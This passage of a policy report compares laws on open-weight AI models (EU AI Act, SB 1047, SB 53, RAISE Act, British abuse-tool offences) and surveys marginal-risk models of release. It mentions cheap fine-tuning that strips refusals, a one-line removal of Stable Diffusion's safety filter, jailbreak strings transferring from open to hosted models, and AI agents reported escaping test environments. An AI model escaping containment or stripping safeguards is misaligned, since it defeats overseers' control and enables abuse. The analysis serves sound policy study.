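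Parliament was more cautious elsewhere in the same Act. A separate offence of running or helping to run an online service for child sexual exploitation carries up to ten years in prison, but requires intent. The nudification offence covers making and supplying a tool but not possessing one, as Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Childrens Wellbeing and Schools Act* explains. The stricter treatment of child abuse tools seems justified because they have no lawful use, although making the accused prove their innocence is still a drawback.

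Regulators enforce the European ban with fines, and a company can break it by marketing a forbidden system even if it intends no abuse. The AI Act's duties on users generally don't cover purely personal activity, so a person who makes such images at home falls mainly under national criminal law. European legislators are also negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to create, possess or distribute models designed to produce child sexual abuse material.

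Under the Take It Down Act, platforms that carry users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. They are not liable if they remove a lawful picture in good faith, and the law gives the person who posted it no right to object. Civil liberties groups warned that people would use the removal process to suppress legitimate material, and President Trump told Congress he planned to use the law himself because of how people treat him online. The removal duty does not directly affect sites that host model weights, because a model file isn't an image.

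A British host is not liable for a user's file if it didn't know the file was an illegal tool and removes it promptly on finding out. The offence does not require sites to inspect every model, which would be a heavy burden for a small site. But a host that receives a complaint about a borderline model has good reason to delete it, since keeping it risks prosecution.

To find out whether a model can produce abuse images, safety testers may have to produce one, which is a crime in Britain. The new Act gives a defence to people who handle an illegal tool to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and separate defences to the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom. It has no general defence for academic research, and none of its defences covers making the images. The British government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced a separate testing scheme,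 under which designated bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation could examine models. University researchers without that status would still be taking a legal risk.

The AI Act exempts research and most testing before a system reaches the market, but national laws on abuse images still apply. The Take It Down Act barely affects testers, because they have no reason to publish what they find.

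### Enforcement without a watcher on every machine

Police can enforce a ban on possession without putting monitoring software on every computer. They can investigate suspects and search their devices, as they already do for abuse photographs. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a new power for border officers to make travellers unlock their devices if officers reasonably suspect them of carrying such material. The power is intrusive, but it requires suspicion of a particular person. Searching only suspects misses many offenders, which a government may accept for a crime it can punish case by case.

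Bans on products depend more on the companies that distribute them. On the first day of the European ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce the AI Act. It is too early to judge the ban by its first day, but websites based outside Europe will remain hard to close.

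### Why narrow bans do not settle the case for general models

Stable Diffusion shows, as the safety side warned, that a release can do harm and that later corrections may not reach the people causing it. The British offence supports the liberty side's claim that a government can punish people who build a harmful tool without banning the general model. Neither shows whether Stability AI should have been free to release the model.

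The licensing proposals of 2023 would probably have allowed Stable Diffusion's release. Stability's founder said training took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, worth roughly $600,000. At the chips' full rated speed, that is about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, less than a five-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold that Anderljung and colleagues discussed. A compute threshold aimed at catastrophic risks can miss a small image model that does serious harm. At that price, another developer could also have built a similar model fairly soon, so withholding Stable Diffusion might only have delayed the abuse. Even a year's delay could have spared some unknown number of victims.

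Child sexual abuse imagery is also an unusually easy case for a narrow ban on tools. The images are illegal in most countries, and a tool made only to produce them has no legitimate users. In biology and computer security, the same knowledge often helps both attackers and defenders, so a specialised model may have both kinds of user. Defining an illegal tool in those fields without banning useful research would be much harder.

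Each abuse image injures someone, but police can still prevent further injuries by finding its maker, whereas prosecuting someone who has already released a pathogen would come too late for its victims. Evidence about abuse images can't show whether open models could enable an attack on that scale, but if they could, governments would have a stronger reason to act before a model's release than they have with image models.

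Narrow bans may also become less useful for image models. The Internet Watch Foundation says single applications now combine functions that used to need separate tools, and require little technical skill. If a general model could produce illegal images without special adaptation, the British offence would not apply to it, because the offence covers purpose-built tools. The government could still prosecute people for the images. To act before images are made, it would have to require safeguards in the general model, as the European ban does, and developers of open models would then bear most of the burden.

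## How statutes treat open developers: SB 1047, the EU AI Act and later laws

When a law requires safeguards in general models, a few words can determine whether an open developer can comply. Early drafts in both Brussels and California seemed to require control over released copies, and lawmakers changed the wording after open-source developers objected.

### The EU Council's draft of 2022

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated risky uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not cover models that weren't built for a particular use. In 2022 the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate, proposed adding duties for general-purpose AI itself, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and cybersecurity.

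Brookings' *The EU’s attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022) describes two exemptions in the Council's text that might have helped open developers. One covered models used only for research and development, which was little help to groups such as EleutherAI that built open versions of large language models for people to use. The other covered developers who both banned misuse of their model and prevented it. An open developer could ban misuse but had no way to prevent it.

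Brookings also feared that a company whose product broke the law would sue the volunteers whose model it had built on. That was speculation, but volunteers have no legal department, so even a small risk of a lawsuit might discourage them. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, gave the example of a student who doesn't publish because they can't afford to comply. According to Techzine's *European Council threatens the future of artificial intelligence*, however, the AI researcher Mike Cook thought a common standard would encourage developers to work with integrity, and that warnings about stifled innovation came mostly from people who wanted no regulation.

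Etzioni's example of the student was a fair objection to this draft, because the draft defined general-purpose AI by its "generally applicable functions" and set no minimum size. A coalition that included Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Creative Commons raised a broader concern in a paper before the final negotiations in 2023. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, which announced the paper, warned that the Act might treat open projects as commercial products or finished AI systems. GitHub had asked for a tailored exemption that took account of the risks of some systems, and open developers got roughly that.

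### What the final Act exempts

The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 gives the provider of a general-purpose model five basic duties. The provider is normally whoever develops the model and first makes it available in the EU. It must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their products
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
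- publish a summary of the content it used for training
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from its two documentation duties, and Article 54 exempts them from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal what data its developer used or whether the developer respected copyright.

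These duties normally apply only to models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or images or video from text. That threshold is low. Training Stable Diffusion took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold, if its chips ran at half their rated speed, as the European Commission assumes for a similar model. The Act's ban on systems that generate abuse imagery has no minimum compute requirement.

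A developer who wants the exemption must let anyone obtain, use, alter and pass on the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Llama therefore does not qualify, though the clause affects very few companies.

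Developers also lose the exemption if they charge indirectly, for instance by offering the model only on a website with paid advertisements, or by collecting users' personal data for anything except the model's security. They may sell optional support. According to the Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, posting a model in an open repository isn't in itself a way of making money from it. Developers may verify the identity of people who download the model, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. That could deter some casual misuse, but anyone who passes the check can legally give the model to others.

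The Open Source Initiative's definition is stricter than the EU exemption in some ways. The exemption requires developers to publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, but not the training code. The guidelines also allow a licence to rule out uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. BLOOM's limits on use, which kept it outside the Open Source Initiative's definition, might therefore be acceptable under the exemption. But another paragraph of the guidelines would allow no restrictions on use apart from terms about crediting the developer and sharing altered versions. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

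### Where the exemption ends

A model loses the exemption if it presents "systemic risk", a category the Act reserves for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP presents this risk. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 open-weight model with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion word fragments. At six operations per weight for each fragment, that is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, at 5 × 10^24, are below it.

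Above the threshold, an open developer has the same obligations as a closed one. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, and it may know this before training starts. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

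The EU AI Act's duties for developers don't forbid publishing a model's weights. The Council's draft would have required developers to prevent misuse, but the final Act requires them to "assess and mitigate" risks, which an open developer can do by removing dangerous material from the training data or testing the model before release. Under the voluntary code of practice, the duty to guard the weights ends when the developer makes them public. Other rules are harder to apply to open models. The European Commission expects developers to keep reducing risks throughout a model's life, and it can order a recall, but a recall wouldn't reach copies that people had already downloaded.

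A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. This argument could help open developers more over time, since the largest training runs now use about fifty times the threshold. But the European Commission won't accept that safeguards make a powerful model safe enough to be excluded from the category. That seems right for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

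The rules for counting FLOP also leave a gap for distillation, the common practice of training a small model on the output of a larger one. Developers must count the computing power used to generate any private training data, but not the power used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore stay below the threshold while inheriting much of the ability of a model far above it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says officials can still place such a model in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But officials would first need to know about the model, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify them.

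### When someone who alters a model becomes its provider

Thousands of people fine-tune open models, and the Act doesn't specify when one of them takes on a provider's duties. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat someone who alters a model as its provider if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

When someone alters a model by ordinary further training of the whole model, each word fragment takes as much computing as it did in the original training, so the rule amounts to comparing quantities of data. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion word fragments, another person would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to become its provider. Almost nobody fine-tunes on that scale, and the European Commission admits that few alterations currently meet the test.

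If the person doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power the original took, the limit is instead fixed at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. The new provider of an ordinary model must document only its own changes and data, but that of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the risks and notify the Commission.

The rule is a poor guide to danger because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power. The guidelines partly allow for this, because they treat the one-third figure only as an indication of whether an alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Officials could in principle argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model changes its systemic risk. The Commission hasn't suggested this, and it would surprise hobbyists who had relied on the figure.

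Responsibility for small alterations therefore probably stays with the original developer. The European Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that a developer can foresee the effects of smaller changes, and removing refusals is one of the most foreseeable changes people make to an open model.

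### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties carried no penalties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, comply.

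The Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it keeps formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough.

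The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On November 6 it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said formal investigations were a possible next step.

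Those questions concern companies that run their own models. Virkkunen also said the Commission had asked the largest developers how they monitor models already on the market, which she described as a duty under the Act. The developer of an open-weight model can do little to monitor it beyond reading bug reports and news stories. The AI Office hasn't yet had to decide in public whether that is adequate, a question that matters more to open developers than the size of the fines.

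### SB 1047, clause by clause

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The version passed that August, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), never took effect, but it was more specific than the EU AI Act about a developer's responsibility for copies that other people alter.

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. The cost test would have become more lenient as chips got cheaper. An H100 performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second needs about 69 million hours for 10^26 operations, which costs $139 million at $2 an hour. At $1 an hour, the same training would cost $69 million and the bill wouldn't have applied. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold,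 but it could have adjusted the $100 million minimum only for inflation. A start-up with a $20 million budget would therefore have stayed exempt unless a new law was passed.

Under SB 1047, a person who fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer had to consider the risks of "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

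The bill's definition of a derivative oddly included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded a copy that somebody fine-tuned for $1,000, unless they also combined it with other software. Such a copy wasn't a new covered model either. The gap may not have mattered much, because the developer still had to test for dangers from later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and removing safeguards, and to consider whether the original model would "materially enable" a critical harm.

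SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The bill's examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. An open developer therefore couldn't defend a release by showing that a rival's covered model already provided the same information.

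Before training began, SB 1047 would have required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Early versions defined this so loosely that open-source developers feared it meant shutting down every copy in the world. The final text covered training, and it covered the model and its derivatives only where the developer controlled them. A company that had published weights would have had to be able to switch off only its own servers. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours was similarly limited to the original model and to derivatives the developer controlled.

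SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue developers, but the main fines would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These fines were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for later violations, so a company that had spent $100 million on computing power could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation. The attorney general could also have sought damages and a court order to stop the violation. Open-source licences routinely disclaim responsibility for harm, but a developer could not have used its licence to escape this liability or shift it to users.

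To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's safety plan with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. If most of those companies offered only hosted models, an open developer could have looked careless because it had no way to block an abusive account. Under the bill, such comparisons were relevant but not conclusive, so a judge could have allowed for the difference.

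### Objections, amendments and the veto

SB 1047's shutdown clause drew some of the fiercest criticism. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if someone might later delete it. The bill as passed doesn't support that reading, because it didn't require developers to shut down copies they didn't control.

Li and other critics had a stronger objection to holding the original developer responsible for what strangers do with its model. A company can't know every use of a model it releases, so its lawyers may prefer that it release nothing. Only a few companies can afford to spend $100 million training a model and then publish it. If those companies stopped publishing, open-source users would suffer even though the bill imposed no duties on them.

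Wiener's August amendments addressed several complaints. They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care, dropped a proposed regulatory agency, limited the main fines to cases of harm or imminent danger, and added the $10 million minimum for people who fine-tune. The final bill also reserved one of nine seats on a supervisory board for a member of the open-source community. These changes removed nearly all the risk to hobbyists and small firms, but a large company that published weights still faced it. Wiener could hardly have removed that risk without exempting the releases that worried him most.

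Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of how they are used. It would have covered a huge model doing harmless work but not a small one making decisions in a hospital. That objection applies equally to open and hosted models, so the veto did not settle the dispute over open weights.

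### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

A year later, California passed SB 53, also by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but mostly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

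SB 53 has no exemption for open models, but it has little need for one because it contains no shutdown duty and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Its security provision requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, so it is compatible with open release. Someone who fine-tunes a published model doesn't become a frontier developer unless they use more than 10^26 operations themselves.

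| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duties begin | Above 10^25 FLOP, or by official designation | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Open-source exemption | From documentation duties, below the systemic-risk level | None | None |
| When a modifier takes on the duties | Above about a third of the original's computing power | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP and above $10 million | Above 10^26 FLOP of their own |
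| Stopping a released model | The Commission can order a recall | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No shutdown duty |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

New York's RAISE Act moved in the same direction. Like SB 1047, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the final law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, which is less time than SB 53 allows. It also drops the ban on release, which matters more to open developers because they can't rely on monitoring to keep the risk reasonable after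 they publish a model's weights.

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were each trained with about a twentieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold or less, so neither would have been a covered model under SB 1047 or a frontier model under SB 53. Much of the alarm about SB 1047's effect on open-source AI concerned models that few open developers could build at the time.

### What one graphics card can do

The laws' supporters are right that nobody training a model alone on a home PC will cross the compute thresholds by accident, so Etzioni's student has little to fear on this point. A high-end gaming card can sustain roughly 6.6 × 10^13 useful operations per second. At that rate, a single card would need about 48 years to reach 10^23 FLOP, where the EU's basic duties normally begin, about 4,800 years to reach 10^25, and about 48,000 years to reach 10^26.

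If the owner downloads a model with 7 billion weights and fine-tunes it on 100 million word fragments, equivalent to several hundred novels, the job takes about 4.2 × 10^18 operations, or 18 hours of arithmetic on the same card. In practice, the card's limited memory may slow the job, though common methods that train only a small set of added weights reduce this problem. The job uses less than a two-millionth of 10^25 FLOP. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion fragments, the job also uses about a fifty-thousandth of the compute that would make the owner a provider under the EU's one-third rule.

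Training a model to stop refusing requests takes even less computation. Researchers have done it with a few hundred examples or fewer, and training on a thousand examples of 500 tokens each would take the graphics card about five minutes. Because the thresholds count computing operations, they exempt both a hobbyist who teaches a model medical Latin and one who strips out its safeguards.

A threshold for alterations low enough to cover someone who spends five minutes removing a model's refusals would also cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model, and officials could enforce it only by monitoring personal computers. The remaining option is to act earlier and require the original developer to consider what its model will do after such a change. SB 1047 included this requirement explicitly, and the EU's guidelines seem to imply it for systemic-risk models.

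Open-source critics say it is unfair to make developers answer for what strangers do. The cost of testing is a weak objection, though. If a hobbyist can remove a model's refusals in an evening, a company that has spent $100 million on training can afford to do the same before release and test what the altered model can do. A bad result would burden the company more than the test. SB 1047 would then have forbidden it to publish the weights if the remaining risk was unreasonable, though it might still have been able to offer the model from its own servers. SB 53 would let the company publish if it followed its own safety plan and disclosed what the law requires. Under the EU Act, the AI Office would have to decide whether anything a developer does before an open release can count as enough.

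## The marginal-risk test and a model of whom withholding delays

Most researchers now agree that a regulator should judge an open release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. They disagree about what to compare a release with and who should have to supply the evidence.

### The case for caution in 2023

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had done more good than harm until then. They worried that models likely to appear soon might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not that capable, but advised developers and governments to assume that the next generation could be.

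Supporters of open models often point to open-source software, where publishing the code tends to help defenders more than attackers because many people find and fix the bugs. Seger and colleagues expected the advantage to shift towards attackers as models became more capable. Finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, the fixes are often difficult, and nobody can make users install them. Attacks may be much easier. For example, deleting one line of Stable Diffusion's code switched off its safety filter.

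Published weights can also help people attack models whose weights were never published. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that make a model obey requests it would normally refuse. The strings also worked on the hosted models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Seger and colleagues would keep open release, but they recommended that developers first test what a model could do after someone had fine-tuned it for harm. If the result was too dangerous, the developer could release the model in stages or give researchers and auditors supervised access, and perhaps publish the weights once society was better prepared. Governments would enforce this through liability, licences or fines. Supervised access could preserve much of the benefit of outside scrutiny, but not the privacy and independence of running a model locally.

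### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to check claims about such dangers. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted their method from computer security and tried it on attackers who use an open model to find flaws in software:

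1. Identify the threat. The attacker has a model search for flaws automatically. The attacker might be a lone hacker, a small group or a state agency, and their resources differ greatly.
2. Establish the existing risk. Attackers already had automated tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program strange inputs until it fails. They also need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
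3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report bugs, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with one. Hosting offered no obvious protection either, since ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted the same flaw in a piece of code, and a provider would struggle to tell a criminal's request from a programmer's.
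5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. Google had already used language models to extend its automated testing of open-source software.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The assessment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't greatly favour attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of the models of early 2024 was low, but open models have since become far better at hacking. If attackers now gain more from a model than defenders do, the assumptions in the last step no longer hold, and neither does the conclusion.

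The test doesn't always favour release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images, they found a considerable marginal risk. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it without expertise. They thought it was no longer feasible to stop general image models from spreading, but that authorities could and should act against models tailored to making these images. Britain's offence on child abuse tools follows similar reasoning.

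### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked how many of the six steps it covered. Only a 2023 study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, by David Thiel and others, covered all six. Thiel's team measured the existing problem and found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They also showed that most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and assessed the available defences.

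The other six studies had gaps. One on biological weapons explained how an untrained person might obtain a pandemic pathogen with a model's help, but didn't compare the model's information with what was already on the internet. Another showed that language models made propaganda cheaper to write, but didn't examine the cost of running the fake accounts that spread it, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably the larger expense.

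Kapoor and colleagues also assessed Seger and colleagues' work, another of the six, but only on cyberattacks. They found that it named no particular attacker, did not say how much harm malicious software was already doing, and made no comparison with hosted models or the internet. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but Seger and colleagues were mainly warning about future models, so they couldn't have cited incidents involving them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a study with a gap can still be right, but it is not enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk.

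Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. If developers may publish until someone demonstrates a marginal risk, evidence of a very serious danger may arrive only after an irreversible release. Özcan and colleagues want safety assurances before powerful models are open to everyone, which puts the burden on developers. But a developer can rarely prove that a general-purpose model is harmless, so under that rule a lack of research could be enough to stop publication. American courts that treat weights as speech would put the burden on the government, as the judges in *Junger* did.

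Kapoor and colleagues also say that their test isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risks, and it can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Monitoring, and small risks that add up

In July 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, published a report that President Biden had commissioned. The report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights then, but also too little to rule out restrictions on future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence on marginal risks and benefits, evaluate it regularly and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to weights.

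This approach works best for harms that build up gradually, such as fraud, because officials can see the trend and respond. It offers less protection against a single disaster, because officials would need to recognise the danger before the most harmful models were published.

The idea of marginal risk spread quickly. In January 2025 the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that governments and researchers should judge openness by its marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, also weighs openness against its marginal risks. It argues that open models need more cautious warning thresholds than hosted ones.

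The main objection, which Bengio and colleagues set out in the 2026 edition, is that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even if each one looks acceptable. If each new open model made a certain attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous one did, the attack would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed after 20 releases. Developers could still pass the test every time, because each released model would become part of the comparison for the next.

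A regulator could avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do in 2023. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have partly done this by excluding other covered models from the comparison. But with a fixed starting point, a regulator can make the opposite mistake of blaming a developer for harm that would have happened without its release.

The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A developer controls only its own release, so it makes sense to ask how much risk that release adds. A legislature can bind every developer in its territory, so it should consider the combined risk their releases would add. But if foreign developers will publish similar models anyway, the legislature may only be able to delay the risk, and it needs to know whom the delay would affect.

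### Adversaries, defenders and opportunists

The preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a laboratory deciding whether to release an AI model it has built, which is useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds it, other people may still find a substitute by stealing the weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through an intermediary, building their own model or downloading one from a foreign competitor.

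Commey divides these people into three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the money and skill to try several of these routes.
- Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect and maintain software. They often have small budgets, and they can't break the law to get a model.
- Opportunistic misusers would do harm with a capable model that was free and easy to use, but won't go to much trouble to find one.

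The time each group takes to find a substitute follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of finding one in the next month stays the same however long the group has already searched. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). That probability also measures what an immediate release would have added by then, since a release adds nothing for a group that already has an equivalent.

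Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If one unit of capability means having full use of the model, and the model is equally useful to everyone, release adds the following amounts:

| Group | Average wait if the laboratory withholds the model | Added by release, after one year | Added by release, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 0.15 |
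| Defenders | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | No substitute | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Restriction therefore gives an advantage in access to whichever group, adversaries or defenders, finds substitutes faster. If adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release would add 0.82 to adversaries' access after one year but only 0.22 to defenders'.

The result also depends on how useful the model is to each group. At the baseline rates, release adds more to adversaries after one year if the model is at least 1.3 times as useful to them as to defenders. In Commey's own baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries, so the amounts are nearly equal, at about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders instead of 0.39 and 0.50.

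Opportunists gain the most from release, so the case for it depends heavily on how much harm they do. Suppose a unit of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. After one year, defenders have gained 0.11 units more than those adversaries. Release then improves security only if a unit causes less than about a ninth as much harm in opportunists' hands as in sophisticated adversaries' hands. This calculation leaves out the other benefits of open models, such as privacy, and the disadvantage of being unable to recall them.

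A faster adversary therefore does not by itself justify release. But if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding this one does not reduce what that state can do, and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Restriction would then need another justification, such as keeping the model from opportunists.

### Four release policies

Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time, then subtracting a one-off cost for losses that nobody can reverse. Each policy comes out best under some conditions. The last column shows how often each one won across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

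| Policy | What the laboratory does | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Hosts the model or admits only approved users | Severe opportunistic misuse and slow adversaries | 18.3% |
| Defenders first | Gives selected defenders the model early, then publishes it with safeguards | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from broad defensive access | 31.3% |
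| Open weights with safeguards | Publishes immediately, with refusals that a skilled user can remove | Moderate misuse, especially if adversaries are fast | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Publishes immediately with few safeguards | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

Commey chose the rates, benefits and harms to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. They also depend heavily on the range of assumptions, and someone could choose a range that favors the answer they want. Controlled access won 7.7% of the combinations when Commey narrowed the range. When he widened it, controlled access won 32.3%, almost as many as open weights with safeguards.

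The comparisons are more useful for showing which facts matter. Controlled access came out ahead in 25.3% of the combinations in which adversaries were slowest relative to defenders and 12.9% of those in which they were fastest. Opportunistic misuse made a larger difference, with controlled access ahead in 2.5% of combinations where misuse was lowest and 38.2% where it was highest. A debate about whether a hostile government already has a similar model can therefore overlook opportunistic misusers, whose behaviour affects the choice most.

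The results also suggest that removable safeguards are worth having. Commey's baseline assumes that they stop none of the sophisticated adversaries but deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, and that they make defenders 13% less effective. Under those assumptions, publishing without safeguards ranked last of the four policies. It could be the better choice if safeguards deterred few people or often obstructed legitimate work.

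### Giving defenders a head start

Releasing a model to defenders first resembles a common practice in computer security. A researcher who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing the details. The laboratory would give selected defenders early access to the model so they could find and fix weaknesses before everyone else received the weights.

Early access protects people only if defenders finish putting it to use before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average, and a three-month head start succeeds about 42% of the time and a one-year head start about 70%. Waiting longer achieves little, because the chance of success can't rise above 72% even if the laboratory never publishes the weights. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries find a substitute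 in three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

A defenders-first policy therefore depends as much on speeding up repairs as on delaying release. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to check flaws found with AI and report them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. The announcement said that Gold Eagle had begun receiving reports but gave no figures on repair times.

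Somebody also has to choose which defenders get access. A large bank would probably qualify, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software might not, especially if the volunteer lives abroad. Those left out would have to wait, and the laboratory or government would have considerable power over who could protect themselves. Commey assumes that selected access achieves a bit less than half the defensive reach of a public release.

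In the baseline, defenders-first release with a head start of 1.72 years narrowly beat immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

### Weaknesses of the model

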